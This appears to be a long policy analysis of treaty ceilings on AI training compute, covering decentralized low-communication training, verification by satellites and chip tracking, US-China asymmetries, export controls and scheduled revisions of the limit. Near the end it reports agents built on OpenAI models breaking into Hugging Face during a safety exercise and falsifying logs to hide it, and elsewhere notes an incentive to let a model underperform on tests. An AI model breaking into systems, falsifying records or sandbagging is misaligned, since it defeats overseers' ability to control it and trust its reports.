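
Low-communication training across many small sites is a bigger problem, because ordinary internet connections can link the sites and each one may look like any other building.

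### How groups of chips train apart

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data. The groups combine their proposed adjustments after every step, which requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

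Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, published a way round this from Google DeepMind. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, and a round of training goes like this:

1. Every group starts with the same parameters.
2. Each group trains its own copy for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each group works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
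4. The groups average these changes and use the average to adjust the shared model, which is called the outer update.
5. Every group receives the adjusted model and starts the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and four groups move it to 1.10, 1.14, 1.16 and 1.20 after 500 local steps. The average change is 0.15, so the simplest outer update sets the shared parameter to 1.15. DiLoCo's outer update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which worked better in the experiments.

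The groups exchange changes once every H steps instead of at every step, which cuts communication by a factor of about H. In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model of 150 million parameters, exchanging changes every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

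Developers can also compress what the groups send. INTELLECT-1, an early public run, synchronised every 100 steps and sent 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which together cut communication 400-fold.

### What is lost as groups multiply

When groups train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging their changes loses some of what each has learned. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by training models with separate groups and with ordinary training on the same amount of data. The table gives the change in prediction error compared with ordinary training.

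| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Using more groups makes the result worse, though less so for larger models. These small percentages matter because prediction error falls so slowly with compute that making up a 1% difference can take a lot more compute. Epoch AI estimates from the same results that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to make up for it.

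If that pattern continued, each doubling of the number of groups would raise the compute needed by about 14%. Ten thousand groups would need about six times as much as a single cluster. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it goes well beyond the evidence, because Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight groups. Douillard and colleagues tried 64 groups with their small model, which performed barely better than with eight despite using eight times as much compute.

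The loss lowers the quality of the model but not the amount of compute counted. At a sixfold loss, a run of 10^26 FLOP over thousands of sites would produce a model about as good as a centralised run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would still count as 10^26 under a treaty. A state that spread out its training would therefore need to hide more computation to match the capability of a forbidden model than if it trained in one place.

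### The size of the public runs

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Thirty contributors supplied the chips. Each group of chips trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent one to seven minutes synchronising with the others.

Covenant-72B was the largest published run of this kind that Rahman knew of in May 2026 (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable chips could join, and at least 70 participants did, with about 17 contributing at any one time. The chips computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged changes to the model for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of their time training.

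| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Powers of ten below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 3.2 |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.3 |

Covenant-72B took half the compute of the 10^24 ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, but only about 1/200 of 10^26 and 1/1,000 of what Grok 4 took. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, though it did worse on some other tests. Llama 2 70B dates from 2023 and took almost twice as much compute, but better data may explain more of Covenant-72B's efficiency than the training method does. Spreading training across many sites evidently doesn't guarantee a good model, since Consilience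 scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give on a test with four options per question, despite using nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used it to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Participants' machines generated and scored attempts at mathematics and coding problems, trusted validators checked the submissions, and central machines updated the model. Participants could keep working with a slightly outdated copy while waiting for the new one, so slow connections delayed the work much less.

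In December 2025, Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised reinforcement-learning run to date, but it gave no compute total for the run. It reported that generating the model's attempts at problems took four times as much compute as training on them. A treaty that counted only the compute used to adjust parameters would therefore miss four-fifths of such a run. Much of the generation can also happen on consumer graphics chips, which a registry of specialised AI chips wouldn't cover.

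### How quickly they are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralised training runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

The recent record is less dramatic. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about fifteen months later, which is roughly fivefold a year. A fixed ceiling also doesn't move, so public runs would reach it well before they caught up with the frontier. Starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026, they would cross each power of ten at about these dates:

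| Training compute | At twentyfold a year | At fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Mid-2026 | Late summer 2026 |
| 10^25 | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 10^26 | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |

These are extrapolations, and the slower rate rests on only two runs. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised developers will match the frontier this decade, because it would be hard to recruit enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. The Bitcoin network is a more generous comparison because its equipment is worth about $30 billion, and that sum would buy enough AI hardware for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

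Neither comparison is very informative about a state that wants to cheat. A government that already has the chips and can move them doesn't need to recruit volunteers. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. But under a treaty, a government hiding a run from a rival may prefer an inefficient run that nobody notices to an efficient one in a data centre that satellites can photograph.

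The public runs raise a different problem for a reciprocal limit, because it may be unclear which country is responsible for a breach. INTELLECT-1 ran in five countries. If a similar run crossed the ceiling with contributors in both the United States and China, each government could blame the other. However, these projects operate openly, as INTELLECT-1 did with its public dashboard, and they have organisers whom a government could order to stop.

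### Low ceilings and high ones

Spreading a training run across many sites can make it harder to detect without changing its compute count or, apart from the efficiency loss, what the model can do. Inspections and chip tracking were supposed to make low compute limits enforceable by shrinking the largest site a state could hide. If small sites can train a model together, the size of the largest hidden site matters much less than the total number of hidden chips.

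Training across many sites is a particular problem for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets a very low ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and exempts small clusters. One exempt cluster would need about two years to reach the ceiling, but several could share the work. Rahman, who like Scher works at MIRI, concludes from a simulation that low-communication training could exceed the ceiling, although at a higher cost than training in one place. The simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments, but Covenant-72B, which was not an attempt to evade a treaty, came within a factor of two of the ceiling.

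A higher ceiling is harder to break by spreading training across many sites. If the deadline and the size of each site stay the same, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs a hundred times as many sites as one of 10^24. On Epoch AI's extrapolation, having that many more groups would also reduce efficiency by a further factor of 2.5. The state would have to acquire, power and maintain all the hardware, and each extra site adds another chance for something to go wrong.

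Satellites alone could police a high ceiling, between about 1.3 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only if a cheating state had a single hidden site. A handful of large sites, each just below the detection floor, could work together to exceed the top of that range in a year. So even governments that chose a high ceiling would need both satellite images and some control over chips.

### What a state would still have to hide

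The best counterargument is that a distributed run needs at least as many chips as a centralised one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking chips from the factory onwards to keep working as training sites shrink, because inspectors follow each chip separately. But tracking would miss chips bought or smuggled before it began, and developers can mix different types of chip in one run.

Staffing is another constraint, and small sites could ease or tighten it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces. Rahman replies, in effect, that the whole operation needs more people, since somebody has to install and maintain equipment at every location, and any of those people might talk.

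Both can be right, because the chance of discovery grows with the number of sites. If each site independently had a 2% chance of exposure in a year, a rival would have an 18% chance of discovering at least one of ten sites and an 87% chance of discovering at least one of a hundred. The 2% is invented, and the risks wouldn't be independent, because one supplier or talkative engineer could expose many sites at once. But a low ceiling is much harder to enforce, because a run just large enough to break it may need so few sites that the chance of exposure stays small.

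Finding one site also wouldn't prove that a state had broken a limit on total training compute. The site might have performed only a small share of the operations, and Rahman warns that investigators may be unable to show that it belonged to a larger run. A separate duty to declare small clusters would help, because an undeclared cluster would itself be a breach.

Rahman thinks chip registries and whistleblower programmes would work well against private groups but less well against states. Whistleblower programmes would lose more of their effectiveness, because Washington can offer a reward but can't easily protect an engineer in a Chinese government facility, and Beijing would have the same problem in the United States. A government could also staff the sites with people who already have security clearances, and it may be able to buy equipment without leaving the records that a private company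 would. It would still need the chips, so a reliable count of them is more useful to its rival than a search for suspicious buildings.

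## Whether the limit means the same to Washington and Beijing

A reliable count of chips would help each government enforce a limit, but it would also show how unequal the two countries are. The United States has more chips and has carried out larger known training runs, so the same limit would require the two countries to give up different things.

### Chips, training runs and models

Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the average chip is as fast as an H100, China has about a tenth of the total computing power, but many newer chips are faster, so its true share could be smaller.

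The largest known American training run, Grok 4, used about 14 times as much compute as the largest known Chinese one, GLM-4-Plus. Both runs date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the leading Chinese open models lag by only about four months, which is less than a 14-fold gap in compute should produce. Training compute at the frontier has been growing about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency perhaps threefold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. A country with the same algorithms and a fourteenth of the compute should therefore be about a year behind. A four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute.

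Chinese developers may have carried out much larger training runs than outsiders know about. They may also get more capability from the same amount of compute, or train on the outputs of American models. Benchmarks may also overstate how close their models are to American ones.

If China has large undisclosed training runs, a treaty ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would restrict both countries. If Chinese developers have instead kept up mainly by learning from American models, a ceiling that held back the best American models would soon slow them too, and the United States would lose less of its lead than one would expect from the compute figures.

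### Whom each ceiling restricts

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Largest known American run | Largest known Chinese run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 500 times over the limit | 36 times over |
| 10^26 | 5 times over | Under it, with room to grow 2.8-fold |
| 10^27 | Under it, with room to double | Under it, with room to grow 28-fold |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent leading developers in both countries from training new models on anything like the scale they use now, though American companies would lose more in absolute terms. Scher and colleagues deliberately set this limit slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, and they give DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as an example.

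A ceiling of 10^26 looks far more lopsided, because no known Chinese run exceeds it. But that may have changed. If the largest Chinese run has grown fivefold a year since mid-2025, it passed 10^26 in early 2026. The ceiling would then restrict Beijing too, and more so with each year of negotiation.

A limit of 10^27 would not require either country to give up anything it is known to have done. At the same growth rate, American runs would have passed 10^27 around the end of 2025, and Chinese runs would pass it in the summer of 2027. China would therefore mostly be promising not to do larger runs in the future, while American companies might have to stop runs they already do in private.

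### What an equal number takes from each side

A ceiling removes only part of the American hardware lead. Both countries have enough chips for any single run it permits. China, with about two million H100-equivalents, could do roughly 250 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year if it used its chips for nothing else.

American companies would still have more chips for everything the ceiling doesn't cover, such as running more experiments, serving more users and using more compute per answer. Since heavy inference can make up for a good deal of missing training, the side with more chips would keep a substantial advantage. But Washington would lose the ability to turn extra chips into one much larger base model.

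A limit on new training creates a different problem for Beijing because it leaves old models in place. Suppose the limit is 10^26 and American companies keep using models trained with 5 × 10^26. Chinese developers couldn't lawfully match that compute, so they would have to wait for better algorithms to make up the difference. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, closing a fivefold gap takes about a year and a half. With a limit of 10^24, the gap is 500-fold and takes almost six years to close.

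A very low ceiling would therefore preserve whatever lead exists at signing for longer, even though it looks more even-handed in the table. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would preserve the lead longer still, because it also restricts research on algorithms. But if the real gap is only four months, Beijing might accept being slightly behind in return for an end to the race.

A training ceiling wouldn't by itself stop China from making or buying more chips. But the measures needed to enforce a low ceiling, such as sending every new chip to a monitored site, would let foreign inspectors see Chinese chip production. A ceiling also wouldn't oblige Washington to lift its export controls, so China could promise not to train larger models and still be unable to buy the chips it wants for running the ones it has.

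### The limit Washington has already imposed

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States published a new restriction on Chinese access to computing power. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the restriction was meant to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

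The rule has a numerical threshold. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working in 16-bit format, it comes to

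989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750.

At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese company could in principle rent chips at several unconnected data centres, but the threshold applies to the combined capacity of data centres that are linked and share computing work. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed before it took on Chinese customers.

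This is a fairly tight limit for Chinese companies that rent compute abroad, and the United States accepted nothing comparable in return. Nor did it accept anything comparable when the Treasury set its earlier thresholds for investment in Chinese AI developers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

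Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap. The remote-access rule makes that suspicion easy to understand. If an American proposed equal ceilings, an official in Beijing would have good reason to ask whether the export controls would continue, and at present they almost certainly would.

### What the experts want

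Chinese objections go beyond fairness. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a government-linked research institute in Beijing, argued in September 2026 that a single threshold is unlikely to separate safe AI from unsafe AI permanently. He prefers graded levels of risk. Better algorithms and greater use of compute during inference support his doubt, because they make the systems allowed under a fixed ceiling more capable every year.

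But graded levels would be harder for rivals to use. Someone has to assign each model a level, and two governments that distrust each other may well disagree about a model that only one of them has tested. Liu's proposal would probably work better as a shared scale for discussing risk than as a limit whose breach would end a treaty.

Some American critics reject any cap on a countable quantity. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), for example, expect cheating. Their case is strong against a ceiling of 10^24, which a state might exceed with a hundred or so hidden chips, but weaker at 10^26 or above, where a state would have to hide thousands. The strength of their case also depends on how much a state could gain by cheating, which might not be much for several years if the ceiling already leaves China room to grow.

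Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, sees competition between the two countries as the obstacle. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind, nor does the United States have much reason to accept one that would let China catch up.

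Several other specialists would rather start with managing crises. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason for one government to alert the other would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as from an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants the two governments to handle accidents during AI research separately from deliberate attacks, and to refer anything that affects nuclear command quickly to their leaders.

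These proposals require much less of either side. A government that reports a runaway agent doesn't have to give up a model, and both countries benefit from knowing that a cyberattack was an accident. But even a warning can reveal a weakness, and Triolo thinks the notification channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Advocates of a joint ceiling think unequal sacrifice matters much less than the experts on US-China relations suppose. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built by either country could kill everyone, so a lead in building it is worth very little. If both governments believed this, most of the inequality would disappear.

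### What the governments have agreed

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They described the dialogue in nearly identical terms, as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. But in the statements quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese version calls it the "AI Dialogue".

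The difference in names is minor, but it shows how early the talks are. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz adds that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. According to Triolo, each government would still need to make its own companies report incidents before it could pass the reports on.

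Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out modest aims before the next meeting. On 10 November, he said the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account mentions no limit on training and attributes no remark about AI to Trump.

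The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that this agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

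The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced on his return could in theory include a ceiling. But in a speech in Shenzhen that week, he had promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent also argued, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. To an official who believes this, a ceiling that reduced the lead would make the country less safe unless it reduced some other danger by more.

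Shared vocabulary, testing methods and triggers for notification are therefore up for discussion, but a training ceiling isn't, at least in public. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026).

### Whether a payment could make up the difference

In the skyscraper experiment, a difference of one dollar in a hundred reduced coordination to little better than chance. The differences between 10^24, 10^26 and 10^27 are far larger. Unlike the players, however, negotiators can compensate the side that gets the worse deal.

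To see when this would work, let q be the amount by which a joint ceiling reduces the chance of an AI disaster, W what the disaster would cost a country, and S what the country sacrifices by accepting the ceiling. The country will accept without payment if

q × W > S.

If one country gains less from the limit than it gives up, the other can make up the difference out of its own gain. When the payment is worth as much to the receiver as it costs the giver, this can work only if the two countries together gain more than they give up.

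Suppose each country would lose 100 in a disaster, and that under a ceiling of 10^26 the United States would lose 10 and China 2. These values are invented to show how beliefs and payments interact.

| How much the ceiling reduces the risk | American gain or loss | Chinese gain or loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points, both agree | −5 | +3 | No payment is large enough |
| 8 points, both agree | −2 | +6 | China could pay between 2 and 6 |
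| 12 points, both agree | +2 | +10 | Both accept without payment |
| 5 points in Washington's view, 8 in Beijing's | −5 | +6 | China could pay between 5 and 6 |

A payment can save a deal that one side would narrowly reject, but it can't do much if neither side thinks the danger is serious. The negotiators would also have to agree on its size, since any payment from 2 to 6 in the second row would leave both countries better off.

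Payments in kind may be an exception. Critical minerals might be worth 5 to American manufacturers, while China would lose only 3 in bargaining power by supplying them. Then even the deal in the first row would roughly break even for both countries.

The United States and China have already tried such a trade. The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes a 2025 understanding in which Washington would hold off new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady supply of Chinese critical minerals. By November 2026, American officials were complaining that the minerals were arriving too slowly and in smaller amounts than expected. Washington had also published its remote-access rule, and Beijing was warning of countermeasures. The wider truce was due to expire on 10 January.

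This precedent is discouraging, but delivering the minerals over time is useful because China can stop sending them if the United States breaks its side of the bargain. A single large payment at signing would give the receiver no further reason to comply. But a dispute over shipments could also end the compute limit, even if neither country had trained a forbidden model.

If the ceiling is low, Washington might be the side that has to make a concession, perhaps by allowing more chip sales. It currently licenses sales to China of chips up to Nvidia's H200, but Bessent says that Chinese buyers are ordering few of them while China builds up its own chip industry. KJZZ reports that Trump wants to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none. Beijing may therefore value an offer of older chips less than Washington assumes, and an offer of the newest ones would be hard for Trump to defend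 at home.

Selling China more chips would also make it easier to evade the limit, unless the chips went to monitored sites. If they did, the sale could help with verification, because China would be accepting inspectors in exchange for chips it wanted. Chinese companies could use the chips to serve customers, while the limit kept them from training larger models.

### What would have to change about the danger

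The table suggests that beliefs about danger matter more than payments, and those beliefs are changing in the United States. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Trump's view is less clear, since he called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen and then worried at the White House that it "may be too super".

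Greater alarm about AI wouldn't necessarily lead either government to favour a ceiling. If a new model impresses both governments with what AI can do, they may expect an accident with such a system to be worse. But they would also see a lead as worth more in a war or a trade dispute, so either might conclude that it needs to move faster.

Evidence that developers can't control their own systems is more likely to help, since it makes a lead worth less to the country that has it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is an example. Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models got into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Beijing could see this as a reason for Americans to slow down but not for China to do so. A similar failure in a Chinese laboratory, disclosed through the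 new channel, would make the danger look more like a shared one.

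## Limits revised on a schedule

If better algorithms keep changing what 10^26 operations can produce, the obvious fix is to keep measuring operations but change the limit over time. The two governments could write a formula into the treaty, such as "the ceiling falls to a third of its value each year". They could also let a technical body set the number as evidence comes in, or sign a fixed number and renegotiate when it no longer suits them.

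These options differ most when the two sides cannot agree on a change. A ceiling set by formula then keeps falling, while a fixed one stays where it is, which favours whichever side wants a looser limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a fixed ceiling allows about 10% more effective compute every month, so a government could triple the effective compute allowed by stalling for a year.

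### Who moves the number

Scher and colleagues assign the revisions to a technical body. The United States and China jointly appoint its director for a four-year term. The body proposes new thresholds, and either country can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it.

The emergency power would help with sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A yearly formula would have missed that. But if the director responded by lowering the limit by the same factor and one government objected, the new limit could last a month at most.

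To learn when to change the limits, the body could test models trained within them. Al Ramiah and colleagues more specifically suggest adjusting the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If a benchmark score used to take 10^26 FLOP and a new model reaches it with 5 × 10^25, an expert panel could halve the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also keep a substantial safety margin, because such tests are imprecise.

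This would penalise honesty, because a laboratory that reveals a more efficient method lowers the limit for everyone, including itself. It would be better off hiding the method or letting its model underperform on the test. A formula removes that incentive because the limit falls whether or not the laboratory reveals its method.

The draft treaty also provides for a review conference every three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences. Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may need to be shorter.

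*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating counting standards as well as thresholds. That makes sense for a regulator, but it would give rivals a second way to move the limit, besides changing the threshold. Changing which operations count could double or halve a run's measured compute, a difference equivalent to seven or eight months of progress at a threefold annual rate.

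Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without passing a new one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 in September, more than two years after the law's adoption. The United States and China would probably take longer to revise a shared limit if each could veto a change.

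In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looks at how a treaty with a compute ceiling should end or change. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for ending once it has succeeded. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied state may leave.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state surrender or disable its larger chip clusters.

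If training efficiency triples each year, a fixed ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would, after five years, allow a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP to train when the agreement was signed. To keep capability at the original limit, the ceiling would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by then.

### A ceiling that falls out of sight

A schedule that holds capability constant divides the ceiling by the efficiency gain:

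ceiling after t years = 10^26 ÷ g^t

The ceiling reaches 10^24 after ln 100 / ln g years, where g is again the yearly gain in efficiency. That is 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6 and 1.7 years if g is 16. At 60-fold, the top of MIRI's range, it would take a little over a year.

As the ceiling falls, a state needs fewer chips to break it. Breaking a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 7,900 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. The table shows when smaller sites would be enough, and its second column gives their view of how easy those sites would be to find.

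| Site that could break the ceiling within a year | How hard it is to find | If g is 3 | If g is 6 | If g is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | After 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 100 H100s | Quite difficult below this size | 4.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 16 H100s | Exempt from monitoring under their treaty | 5.6 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1 H100 | Not discussed | 8.2 years | 5.0 years | 3.2 years |

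The 7,900 chips needed at the start would fit in a site too small for satellites to detect, so satellite monitoring alone wouldn't be enough to enforce this schedule, even on its first day. If the ceiling started at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, satellite monitoring would be enough for about 15 months with threefold gains, or six months with 16-fold gains.

The last row is close to the end point described in *The Closing Window* (2026), which warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Lowering the compute limit would make that training illegal but would not make it easier to detect.

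The schedule stays enforceable only if the largest site a state can hide shrinks as fast as algorithms improve. Inspections and chip tracking might achieve this for a while. Reducing that site from 10,000 H100s to 1,000 would offset 2.1 years of algorithmic progress at threefold gains a year, or ten months at 16-fold. Going from 1,000 to 100 would offset the same amount again but would be much harder. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

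Governments could instead try to slow algorithmic progress, which is the purpose of the research ban in the draft treaty. If the ban worked, the ceiling would hardly need to fall. MIRI adds that scaling laws might then support firmer predictions, so the technical body would have better evidence for setting the ceiling.

The ceiling alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight compute caps would slow it dramatically, and suggests combining caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks. Gundlach and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

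Without such a slowdown, the two governments can keep the limit at a level they can verify and accept that it will allow increasingly capable models. They can also keep lowering it to hold capability constant until it is too low to verify, or stop at the lowest level they can verify. If inspectors could reliably find sites with 1,000 H100s, a limit starting at 10^26 operations could be lowered to hold capability constant for a little under two years, assuming training efficiency triples each year. After that, the limit would stay fixed and the capability it allows would rise.

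### One power of ten every two years

A rule for lowering the limit can also be a focal point. "One power of ten every two years" is short and uses the same round numbers as most proposed ceilings. It lowers the limit by a factor of 3.2 each year, which is close to the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress. A government would have trouble justifying a slightly different schedule, such as one power of ten every 26 months.

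Agreeing on the rule in advance would also spare the governments from negotiating every change. In each new negotiation, either side could demand something in return for its consent, or let the limit lapse during an unrelated dispute.

But a schedule requires negotiators to agree on both a starting ceiling and how often to cut it. Suppose they consider four starting ceilings, the powers of ten from 10^24 to 10^27, and a tenfold cut every one, two or three years. If each side picked one of the twelve possible schedules at random, they would match one time in twelve, compared with one time in four if each picked only a fixed ceiling.

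A schedule also invites an argument that a fixed number can avoid. The river on Schelling's map worked as a boundary although nobody claimed it was in the right place. A schedule is supposed to match the pace of algorithmic progress, so either side can object that it doesn't. After four years, the two-year rule would have brought a 10^26 ceiling down to 10^24, and what that allowed would depend heavily on which estimate was right:

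| True efficiency gain per year | Effective compute allowed after four years (FLOP) | Compared with the original ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 6.6 × 10^24 | About a fifteenth |
| 3× | 8.1 × 10^25 | About four-fifths |
| 6× | 1.3 × 10^27 | 13 times as much |
| 16× | 6.6 × 10^28 | About 660 times as much |

Even a neutral body would find the true rate of improvement hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies models that match earlier capabilities with less compute, and warns that a careless version of this method could extrapolate a fivefold gain in one month to a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

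Each government would also have a stake in how fast algorithms are judged to improve. Better algorithms would eventually let Chinese developers match the larger models that American companies trained before the treaty if the ceiling stayed fixed, but a schedule that holds capability constant would prevent them from ever doing so lawfully through training. Beijing would therefore have a reason to argue that progress is slow, and Washington would have a reason to argue that it is fast. Washington's worry about smuggled chips might instead lead it to favor a slower rate, because a steep schedule would soon lower the limit to a level that sites it can't find could exceed. Each government could cite published research for whichever rate it preferred.

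Large cuts to the ceiling would also lead developers to rush to finish their largest runs beforehand. When the ceiling dropped from 10^26 to 10^25, for example, a run of 9 × 10^25 would go from legal to nine times the limit. Smaller, more frequent cuts would reduce the rush, but they would set the ceiling at numbers such as 3.2 × 10^25, which would not stand out to anyone.

A two-year rule is probably harder to agree on than a fixed number, but it would be more useful once the limit needed changing. Both sides would already know that the next limit was 10^25, and a government that wanted a different one would have to ask for an exception.

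### Raising the limit as safeguards improve

The limit could also rise. Finke envisages gradual increases, each following a "relaxation condition" that shows the danger has lessened. A higher limit is easier to check because breaking it takes more chips (about 79,000 H100s to exceed 10^27 FLOP within a year), but someone has to certify that the safeguards have improved.

Finke wants a condition to reflect the level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy its wording and opponents try to keep it unmet. He ranks this above making the condition easy to verify, and the two goals often conflict. Anyone can check that five years have passed, but that isn't evidence about safety. Progress in safety research is better evidence, but governments may disagree about whether there has been enough.

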